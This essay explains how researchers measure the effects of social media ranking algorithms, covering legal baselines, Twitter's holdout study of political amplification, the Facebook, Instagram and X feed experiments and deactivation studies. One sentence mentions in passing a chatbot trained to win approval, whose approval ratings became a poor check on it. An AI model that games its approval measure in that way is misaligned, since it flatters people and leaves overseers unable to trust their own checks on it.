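If one ordering were neutral, everyone could measure harm from it. Some US legislation seems to assume that one is. The *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021), a House bill that did not become law, would have removed platforms' immunity from certain civil rights and terrorism claims involving material they had ranked or recommended. It exempted sorting by date, by user rating, alphabetically, at random or by number of views, as well as results that a user had specifically searched for.

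The *Algorithm Accountability Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Curtis and Kelly, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms don't cause foreseeable injury or death. It exempts chronological sorting and the initial results of a user's search. Senator Kelly's office refers to "neutral ranking methods" in its *Algorithm Accountability Act One Pager* (2025), though the bill itself doesn't call chronological order neutral. New York has already enacted a similar exemption in its SAFE for Kids Act. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1500* (2024), a feed of accounts the user subscribed to is not an "addictive feed", as long as the platform doesn't order it by other information about the user. The law takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026).

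The bill's stated reason for the 2021 exemptions is that such orderings are "obvious, understandable, and transparent" to a reasonable user, and Stray and colleagues accordingly treat it as a bill about users' control over what they see. Lum and Lazovich instead read the exemptions as a strong hint about which algorithms lawmakers consider neutral. But a transparent rule isn't necessarily neutral. An alphabetical list, for example, is easy to understand but favours people whose names come early in the alphabet.

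Companies sometimes make the rival claim that the personalized feed is the neutral one because it follows each user's interests. Federal judge Edward Davila used similar language when he denied requests by Meta, TikTok and Google to block the feed provisions of SB 976. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described a personalized feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

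That is weak evidence that feeds add nothing to user demand. Davila was deciding whether the feeds were likely to count as the companies' own speech, which the First Amendment would protect, not estimating their effects. The companies had argued that the feeds were their speech, partly because their employees had made expressive decisions such as telling the algorithms to maximize engagement. Davila was not persuaded, but a company that calls its objective self-expression will find it harder to argue elsewhere that users alone determine the result. The dispute continues, and MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state defended the restrictions before the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in October.

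Lum and Lazovich's own objection is that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and those accounts are not a neutral record of what the user wants, because the platform influenced the choice. It suggested some of them, put others at the top of search results, and for years showed some people's posts more often than others'. If a platform recommends one of two equally interesting new users three times as often as the other, that person will probably gain more followers and so appear in more chronological feeds. Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds then subtracts the advantage that the platform gave. Lum and Lazovich show in a simulation that this can hide a bias completely, and they argue that every baseline that relies on the current state of the system has the same weakness.

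Keller reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Users post a great deal of "borderline" material, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules, and a chronological feed would show more of it. But what counts as borderline depends on the rules. If a platform bans full nudity, Keller expects it to get more partial nudity. So the supposedly untouched feed also depends on the platform's decisions.

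The objection is sound, but it matters more for some uses of the baseline than for others. A chronological comparison can still correctly predict what would happen if a platform switched off its ranking tomorrow and everyone kept the accounts they now follow, which a regulator considering that change needs to know. But it does not measure everything the platform has done to its users' exposure since they joined, although people often quote it as if it did.

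### Counting exposure without a baseline

For plainly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich propose dropping the comparison with a baseline. If any exposure to a terrorist recruitment video is undesirable, the number of people who see it matters more than whether they would have seen it more or less often in a chronological feed. They suggest tracking impressions directly and calling the result "algorithmic exposure". They treat unfair differences in reach between groups as a separate problem, which they call "algorithmic inequality".

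Under this proposal, a company can't make its count look better by choosing a worse baseline, and a slow deterioration over many updates will show up. The count also includes harmful posts from accounts that users already follow, which a chronological comparison largely cancels out. It is well suited to deciding how much to spend on moderation and checking whether the spending works.

A count of views does not show what the system's objective caused. Suppose a video that teaches a method of self-harm gets a million views. The viewers may have searched for it, received it from a friend, or found it in a feed that promoted it because it held people's attention. The platform should break the count down by route, but even then the count would not show how many people would have found the video anyway, or how many came to harm.

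The proposal also works only where people agree that the content is harmful. They may be able to agree about recruitment videos, but agreement is much harder to reach on angry political posts or diet advice, which can be bad for one reader and useful to another.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline should start from the decision being made, because that determines which alternatives are available. A company considering a rollback can restore the previous version, while a legislature considering a ban needs to know what life would be like without the product. Compensation is less straightforward because it depends on what the company owed the injured person. If it should have kept a ten-year-old off the app, the right comparison is with no app, but if it owed her a safer design, the comparison is with that design. The Algorithm Accountability Act would let people sue over injuries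 "attributable, in whole or in part" to an algorithm's design, but it does not specify which alternative design a court should use for comparison. Its exemption for chronological feeds determines only who can be sued.

An analyst should then report at least one other baseline. The invented feed shows 20 hostile posts in every 100, compared with 12 in a chronological feed and 9 in one built from stated preferences. A regulator who wants to require chronological feeds for minors should report the excess of 8, because the rule would remove that excess. The regulator should also report the excess of 11 over the stated-preference feed, since it suggests that a different objective might remove more hostile posts and keep the useful parts of personalization.

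Each figure also needs a note on what it holds fixed. If both alternative feeds draw on the accounts that minors already follow, and the platform's suggestions led minors to the more hostile of those accounts, then 8 and 11 probably both understate what the platform added.

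## Comparing with a randomized group that never had the algorithm

A chronological feed makes a better baseline if the people reading it chose whom to follow without years of ranked posts influencing them. Twitter had millions of such accounts because, when it began ranking its Home timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts on the old reverse-chronological feed. Experimenters use the term "holdout" for a group that a company keeps off a system for comparison.

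*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared the holdout with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Five of the six researchers worked at Twitter and the sixth was a paid consultant. The data come from April to August 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company, so the figures don't describe X today.

The Conversation reports 11,617,373 users in the held-out group and 46,470,596 in the group with ranked timelines, though many of these accounts were dormant or bots. Nearly 2 million held-out accounts were active each day. Twitter assigned new accounts to a group at random when people created them, and the assignment lasted for the life of the account.

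Held-out users saw posts and retweets from accounts they followed, newest first, with some repeats removed. Ranked users saw posts that Twitter's models predicted they would like, retweet or reply to, including some from accounts they didn't follow. The comparison therefore attributes the effects of both the ordering and the added posts to the system. Ranked users could also switch to newest-first on their phones, although the app eventually switched them back. Huszár and colleagues still counted them as ranked users, which dilutes the difference a little, but excluding them would have made the ranked group partly self-selected.

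The holdout group went without the algorithm only on the Home timeline. As Huszár and colleagues point out, its members still got account suggestions, personalized search results and notifications, so the comparison leaves out the effects of those features.

### Reach and the amplification ratio

The reach of a set of posts is the number of people in a group who encounter at least one of them in a given period, here a day. An encounter means that at least half of the post was on the screen for at least half a second. The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups, allowing for their different sizes:

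amplification ratio = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of held-out users reached − 1) × 100%

If 30% of ranked users and 20% of held-out users see a party's posts, the ratio is 30 ÷ 20 − 1, or 50%. A ratio of 0% means the posts reach the same share of both groups, and a negative ratio means they reach a smaller share of ranked users than of held-out users.

Reach counts each person once a day, so someone who sees one post by a party counts the same as someone who sees forty. It is also measured as a share of all accounts in each group, including those whose owners didn't open Twitter that day. Suppose 50% of ranked users and 40% of held-out users open Twitter, and a party reaches half of the visitors in each group. Its reach is then 25% higher in the ranked group, even though the ranking only made people open Twitter more often. Differences between parties' ratios are therefore easier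 to interpret than any one party's ratio.

Huszár and colleagues counted only what people saw on the Home timeline. A held-out user who missed a senator's post there but found it through search counts as not reached, so the ratio includes some exposure that people would have had without the algorithm.

### What the comparison found

Huszár and colleagues examined posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. The major parties all reached more people on the ranked feed, some over three times as many.

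In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had a higher ratio than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference between the two parties was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals, 167% for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112% for Labour, 176% for the Conservatives). If each Canadian party had reached 10% of held-out users, about 14% of ranked users would have seen the Liberals and 27% the Conservatives.

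Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada. A few famous accounts don't explain it either, at least in those two countries, because the results changed little when the researchers left out leading members of the government and opposition.

Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower ratios than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against the popular idea that ranking by engagement always favours extremes, but it covers only elected politicians, who write a small part of what people read about politics.

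The results for news articles were less clear. Under one organization's ratings of media bias, the ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. Under another's, the main result was relatively low amplification of the partisan left, at 10.5%. An analyst who reports a political bias in a feed should therefore check whether it also appears under different bias ratings.

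### Why parties can differ when their politicians don't

Huszár and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each politician. Some were above 300% and others below zero, but they found no statistically significant association between a politician's ratio and party. This seems to contradict the party results, but the difference arises because politicians' audiences overlap.

Suppose two invented parties have two politicians each. Each politician reaches 10 of every 100 held-out users and 15 of every 100 ranked users, so all four have a ratio of 50%. Of every 100 held-out users, 2 see both members of a party, so each party reaches 10 + 10 − 2 = 18.

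On the ranked feed, 9 people see both members of party A, so the party reaches 15 + 15 − 9 = 21 people. Only 3 people see both members of party B, so it reaches 27. Party A's ratio is 17% and party B's is 50%. The ranking gave all four politicians the same boost, but party A's extra views went largely to people who were already seeing the party.

A party's ratio also depends more on its most widely read members, while the comparison of individuals weights every member equally. Individual ratios varied so much within parties that a modest difference between parties could have gone undetected.

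Which result matters depends on the claim. A citizen worried about what voters see needs the party figure, while a politician who says the algorithm penalizes members of her party needs the individual figures. In 2020, the individual figures would not have supported the politician's claim.

### People outside the holdout affect it

Holdouts are subject to interference, where one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. If the ranking shows a minister's post to your friend, and your friend retweets it, the post can appear in your chronological feed too. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

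In the example with 30% and 20%, suppose that 4 of the 20 points came from retweets by people who saw the post only because of the ranking. With no ranking anywhere, the party would have reached 16% of users, and the ratio would be 88%.

Interference can also work in the other direction. Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who was then a consultant to Twitter, discussed the study in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021). He pointed out that politicians had tuned their posts to the ranked feed that nearly everyone used, and would change their behaviour if everyone had a chronological one. They might post more often, for example. If the party then reached 25% of users, the ratio would fall to 20%. Eckles would not have been surprised if key results had disappeared or reversed.

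Twitter's holdout shows what happens when a small number of people get a different feed and everyone else carries on as before. That is close to the comparison required for a claim about one user's exposure. It doesn't measure the effect of switching everyone to a chronological feed, which a legislature considering such a requirement would need to know.

The holdout captures one kind of adaptation well. Eckles describes a user whose relative often posts political content the user dislikes. A ranked feed might hide most of those posts, whereas a chronological feed shows them all until the user gives up and unfollows the relative, and then it shows none. Comparing the two feeds on a single day would miss the unfollowing, but the holdout can capture it because many of Twitter's held-out users had had four years to unfollow people.

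### A moving treatment and a limited outcome

Twitter kept changing its ranking after 2016, and it used differences between the two groups to decide what to change. It routinely tested its models' predictions on held-out users, though it did not train the models on them. The 2020 comparison is still between randomly assigned groups, so it is informative about the 2020 feed, but it doesn't show which of four years of changes produced the gap between parties. Any measure Twitter was using to tune the feed would also be a poor independent check on it, much as approval ratings were a poor check on a chatbot trained to win approval.

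The study measured exposure rather than harm. Finding out whether the feed changed anyone's views requires measuring those views, as researchers did in a 2023 experiment on X.

### A biased ranking or keener users

The ratio also can't show whether the ranking favours a party or users engage more with that party's posts. For example, two platforms might both score each post by adding the chance of a like to ten times the chance of a reply.

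On the first platform, users have a 10% chance of liking a post by either party, but a 1% chance of replying to party A's posts and a 2% chance of replying to party B's. Party A's posts score 0.20 and party B's score 0.30. On the second platform, users have a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to a post by either party, but the company secretly multiplies party B's scores by 1.5. The scores are again 0.20 and 0.30, so both platforms would rank the posts in the same order, and a holdout could show the same ratios on both.

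When Twitter published the study, it said that amplification is a problem if it results from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people interact with it, and that more analysis was needed to determine the cause. The example shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Even on the first platform, party B's advantage depends on the company's decision to count replies. If the company counted only likes, both parties would score 0.10.

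This may have happened on X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied feeds from 2024 and found that people's likes and reposts matched their stated values better than their replies did. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people often reply to posts they object to, the feed will show them more such posts, and both their habit and X's weighting are causes. Epstein and colleagues say this mechanism still needs a causal test.

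### What went with visibility after Musk took over

A later study, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026), looked at which kinds of account the ranking favoured. It reused the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans that had been collected for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* in February 2023, a few months after Musk's takeover. Its main analysis matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones.

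Right-leaning accounts again gained from the ranked feed among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. The Onion, the Associated Press and the New York Times lost the most.

Efstratiou and colleagues then looked at 2,667 accounts to see what predicted a gain or loss in the number of participants who saw them. Accounts gained viewers if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them, or if more of their posts stirred up conflict. They lost viewers if they posted more about politics or had official verification as a business or government body. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected.

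Once the analysis allowed for these factors, leaning right no longer predicted a gain. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts may have benefited from their behavior and Musk's attention rather than their politics. But leaning left still predicted a loss compared with neutral accounts, so the measured factors don't explain the whole gap. The analysis suggests how the advantage arose, but doesn't remove it. If a feed rewards conflict and one side posts more of it, the feed still gives that side more reach.

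The evidence is also weaker than Twitter's in one respect, because nobody assigned accounts to pick fights or to get replies from Musk. He may have replied to accounts because the ranking was already showing them to him. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two feeds for the same person shows what each feed contains but does not fully separate the algorithm's effect from the user's preferences.

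### Running a sound holdout

Twitter set up its held-out group before launch, which is the best time because those users have not formed habits around the system. If a company removes a feed that people have used for years, it measures only the effect of withdrawing the feed. For a system that already exists, randomly assigning new accounts to have the feed or go without it gives a cleaner comparison than removing it from existing users.

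The company should also decide in advance what it wants to learn. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts run for a long time without anyone learning anything from them. If the company wants to study only the effect of the objective, a chronological holdout like Twitter's is a poor fit because it removes more than the objective.

The required group size depends on the harm. The figures below assume two groups of equal size, independent users and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

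| Effect to detect | Users needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| A change of 0.1 SD in a survey score | 1,600 |
| A change of 0.01 SD in a survey score | 157,000 |
| A rare crisis becoming more common, from 10 to 12 users per 100,000 | 4.3 million |

If only one person in ten answers the survey, the company must invite ten times as many people as it needs responses, and the comparison may still be biased if different kinds of people answer in each group. A holdout of a few thousand users can reveal a moderate change in average mood, but it is nearly useless for detecting a change in rare outcomes such as psychotic episodes or suicide attempts.

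Adding more users doesn't remove interference. One remedy is to hold out whole clusters of people who mostly interact with each other, such as schools. This yields less information per student, because classmates resemble one another. If the correlation between schoolmates is only 0.01, then 500,000 students in 500 schools provide about as much information as 45,000 independent students. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) likewise bases its estimates of detectable effects on the effective number of assigned units and the duration rather than on rows of data. Holding out clusters also doesn't solve Eckles's problem with politicians, who will keep writing for the majority.

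Early results can mislead, so the length of an experiment matters. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments at the platforms typically last between three days and three months. Participants thought effects rarely change direction later, but they named changes to content quality as an exception, and harm claims often concern such changes. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that had held back clickbait and pages full of ads. Those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of showing more ads could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

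These examples concern activity and revenue. Changes in mood or belief could be faster or slower, but a year is still a sensible minimum. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent party audit them. The holdout group would be exempt from design changes, so the comparison would reveal a slow deterioration over many small updates, but not harm that the old design was already causing. A long holdout also needs a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly being harmed.

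The company should log every version of the ranking, with its weights and dates, so that analysts can tell which version caused a difference. For each post, it should record whether the user saw it through a followed account, a recommendation, a search or a notification. It should also record when a post reached a held-out user through someone with a ranked feed, which would give a rough idea of the interference. The analysis must include people who opt out or delete their accounts, since the most badly affected users may be the first to leave. The company should also keep part of the holdout off limits to the engineers who tune the feed, and assess harm in that part with surveys or other measures that nobody has used to train the feed.

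## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm off or on

A researcher who has no holdout like Twitter's must start with people who already use a feed and change it, either by switching the ranking off for people who have it or by switching it on for people who don't. On X, these two experiments did not produce equal and opposite effects.

### Taking the ranking away on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched off the ranking for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. The team included academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited American adults through survey invitations at the top of users' feeds. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group of those who consented saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual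 ranked feed.

People spent less time on the platform when their feed was chronological. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), the project's announcement, compares both groups with the average American who uses the platform at least monthly. The group with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than that average, and the group with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people moved to the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

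The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The percentage changes below are relative, so a 15% rise in political content means its share of the Facebook feed rose from 13.5% to about 15.6%.

| Content | Usual share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Usual share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
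| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, then, the ranking reduced content from untrustworthy sources and increased uncivil content. A company could accurately cite the first result, and a critic the second.

The table gives shares of what people saw, and the chronological group probably saw fewer posts. If both groups scrolled at the same speed, the chronological group on Facebook saw, in total, about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources but about 9% fewer political posts. Total exposure to a type of post can therefore fall even when its share of the feed rises.

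After the three months, the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), issue polarization (how closely their policy opinions match their party's), or political knowledge. Iyer reports no difference in political participation either.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for a long time. Guess and colleagues also raised the possibility of interference, since people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked.

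The experiment also left people's existing friends, pages and groups in place. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing of New York University warned that Facebook's friend and group recommendations may polarize people's networks.

### Emergency measures in the comparison group

The ranked feed changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make misinformation about voter fraud less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

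In a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news-link views was about 24% lower than usual from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the ranked feed than on the chronological one (equivalent to the table's 68.8% increase from the ranked feed to the chronological one). Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

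A rough calculation shows how large that part might be. The lower figures cover a little over half of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and had no effect on the chronological feed, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from comparing one period with another, without a control group, at a time when people may have been posting more election misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues note that such an increase could mean the measures had an effect larger than 24%. The public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

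Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues raised a stronger objection, that the ranking used for comparison changed partway through the experiment. This change is a good reason not to quote the exposure figures as a description of Facebook's feed in an ordinary month. Its effect on the attitude results is harder to determine. If the ordinary ranking does make people more hostile to the other party, a temporarily gentler version could have hidden that effect.

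The measures also make it hard for Facebook to argue that no ranking with less misinformation was available, because it had already run one. Bagchi and colleagues cite reporting in which some employees say the company dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

### Switching X's ranking in both directions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of experiment, run at the same time in the summer of 2023. X let its users choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's cooperation.

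The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of their previous setting. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Some of them had to switch and others stayed where they were, which produced four groups:

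| Feed before and during the experiment | People | Shared Republican priorities | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological, then chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then ranked | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked, then ranked | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, then chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

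The first two rows show the effect of switching the algorithm on. People who moved to the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

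Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, partly to guard against finding an effect by chance after testing many outcomes. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), so the effect could be small or nearly twice the estimate.

The last two rows show the effect of switching the algorithm off, which did not significantly change any of the political attitudes. The index rose by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas it would have fallen by about 0.12 SD if switching off reversed the effect of switching on. A small sample can't explain the lack of a fall, because the switching-off comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison and was precise enough to rule out a fall of 0.12 SD.

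Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization, partisanship or wellbeing. The index of user engagement rose by 0.14 SD among people who switched the algorithm on. It fell by 0.06 SD among those who switched it off, but that drop was not statistically significant.

The results from X and Facebook therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Turning off the ranking changed no measured political attitude in either experiment, and affective polarization stayed the same in both. The new finding concerns opinions about policy and current events, which may be easier to shift in seven weeks than party loyalty. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

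### The accounts people kept following

To find out how the ranking might have changed opinions, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. The liberal share barely differed, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The ranked feeds had fewer posts from news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feeds) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

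The ranking also affected whom people followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was strongest for the accounts of conservative activists, and there was no significant difference for liberal accounts. Among people who began on the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

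The researchers then compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed with those of people who had not. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the first group's feeds. The groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise (the interval is 2.6 to 15.5 points), but it means that a chronological feed can still show the effects of a ranking that is no longer running.

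Gauthier and colleagues attribute the small effect of switching the algorithm off to the accounts users had followed while it was on. If a user finds a conservative activist through the ranked feed and follows them, the activist's posts keep appearing after the ranking is turned off.

The random assignment provides good evidence that the ranking changed whom people followed. It doesn't establish that the new accounts changed their opinions, because posts in the ranked feed could have done that directly. People who switched the ranking off did see different posts, with more from both liberal and conservative news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, although the share of conservative content didn't change significantly. Their opinions may have stayed the same partly because people tend to keep opinions they have already formed.

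### How far the X result can be trusted

The most serious weakness is that people had chosen their feed before the experiment began. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white. They also used X more often and relied on it more for hard news. The people who responded to having the algorithm switched on therefore differed from those who didn't respond to having it switched off.

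Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who rejects X's default feed may also react more strongly when a researcher imposes it. If so, part of the asymmetry would come from personality differences, and the ranked feed might never have shifted its regular users as much as it shifted the people newly assigned to it.

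The newcomers may not have been entirely new to the ranked feed either. It was X's default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used it at some point. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the experiment does not show how the algorithm would affect someone who had just joined the platform.

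Compliance is a smaller problem. For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports, and 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The browser extension showed 89% compliance among those who ran it, though people willing to install a tracking tool may be unusually conscientious. The main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, so lapses would usually make the effects look smaller. The results also held among people whom the extension had confirmed to be on their assigned feed.

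The experiment covers only X in 2023, under Musk's ownership, and X could have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing. A conservative shift is not a harm in itself, so anyone who calls it one has to say which opinions leave people worse off and why. The experiment matters for attribution because it shows that a feed can change both what people think and whom they follow.

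### What each switch measures

The asymmetry is easier to understand if a person's outcome depends on two feeds, the one they had before the experiment and the one they have during it. Write this as Y(before, during), with R for ranked and C for chronological. The experiments then estimate

switching off = Y(R, C) − Y(R, R)

switching on = Y(C, R) − Y(C, C)

A claim that years of ranked posts changed somebody's views usually needs a third comparison. It sets a person who has always had the ranked feed against the same person without it, which is Y(R, R) − Y(C, C). That difference has two parts:

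Y(R, R) − Y(C, C) = [Y(R, R) − Y(R, C)] + [Y(R, C) − Y(C, C)]

The first bracket is the part of the effect that disappears when the ranking stops. A switching-off experiment estimates this part, with the sign reversed. The second bracket is the part that remains, such as the accounts people followed and the opinions they formed. A switching-off experiment can't detect it because both groups have it.

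The figures on Zelensky show how much this could matter. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 41.0% among people who had the ranked feed throughout and 33.4% among those who had the chronological feed throughout, a gap of 7.6 points. Switching the ranked feed off removed only 0.8 points of that gap. The remaining 6.8 points combine any lasting influence of the ranking with differences that already existed between people who had chosen different feeds, and this experiment can't separate the two.

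Switching the algorithm on avoids that problem, because everyone in the comparison had chosen the chronological feed before being randomly assigned. But it measures seven weeks of exposure in a minority of users who had declined the algorithmic feed. Several years of exposure could affect a typical user more, if people keep following new accounts, or less, if the first weeks have the most influence and people later get used to the feed.

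So neither experiment measures "the effect of the algorithm". To estimate the third comparison, researchers would need to run a long-term holdout like Twitter's and measure people's opinions as well as their exposure.

Each experiment still suits a particular decision. A regulator who wants to give existing users a chronological option should look at the effect of switching the algorithm off, and should not expect those users' political attitudes to change within a few months. For choosing the default feed for new users, the effect of switching the algorithm on matters more, and a null result from switching it off is poor evidence that the ranked feed is safe. Companies are wrong to cite that null result to show that their ranking never influenced anyone. Critics are also wrong if they treat 0.12 SD as the harm to the average X user, because most users started on the ranked feed and were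 not in that comparison.

Like Twitter's holdout, both switches change more than what the feed is built to maximize. Experiments that re-rank posts within a ranked feed come closer to isolating the effect of that objective.

### Leaving the platform altogether

If the accounts people follow prolong a feed's influence, then leaving the platform should have effects that switching off the ranking does not, because leaving also cuts off those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may explain why some experiments in which people deactivate their accounts have found political effects.

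The largest of these comes from the same project as the Facebook and Instagram feed experiment. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so that both groups had a similar experience at the start.

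Effects on affective and issue polarization were close to zero, and the data rule out an effect on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Political participation fell by 0.17 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.09 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout did not change.

Leaving Facebook may also have reduced Trump's vote. The estimated effect is equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but it did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Its direction matches that of the X experiment, where less exposure also went with less support for the right.

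This only weakly supports the idea that followed accounts explain the difference. An experiment before the 2018 midterm elections found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization, but the much larger 2020 study did not confirm this. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people see so much political information during a presidential election that one platform makes little difference, or because the two studies asked about different issues.

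Results from other countries vary more. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) ran a deactivation experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and found no overall effect on polarization. They also describe a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which people who left Facebook became more hostile to other ethnic groups. This may be because those who stayed on Facebook saw members of those groups express contrition, while those who left talked mostly with people of their own ethnicity.

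The Bosnian result illustrates that a "no platform" baseline includes whatever people do instead. In the 2020 experiment, people who stayed on Facebook used its app for about 43 minutes a day. Those who left spent roughly 11 extra minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. Among people who left Instagram, other apps took up more than half of the time saved. If the apps that people switch to do similar harm, deactivation experiments will understate the harm that Facebook or Instagram does.

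Deactivation also removes benefits. People who left Facebook scored 0.10 SD lower on a test of recent news. They may have become slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports small improvements in mood, of 0.060 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who left Instagram, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

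These studies can't establish that the product affects mood but the ranking doesn't. Changing the feed on X had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but gains as small as those on Facebook and Instagram could easily have gone undetected there. The studies also covered different platforms, years and users. Testing the idea would require randomly assigning people on one platform to the ranked feed, the chronological feed or no account.

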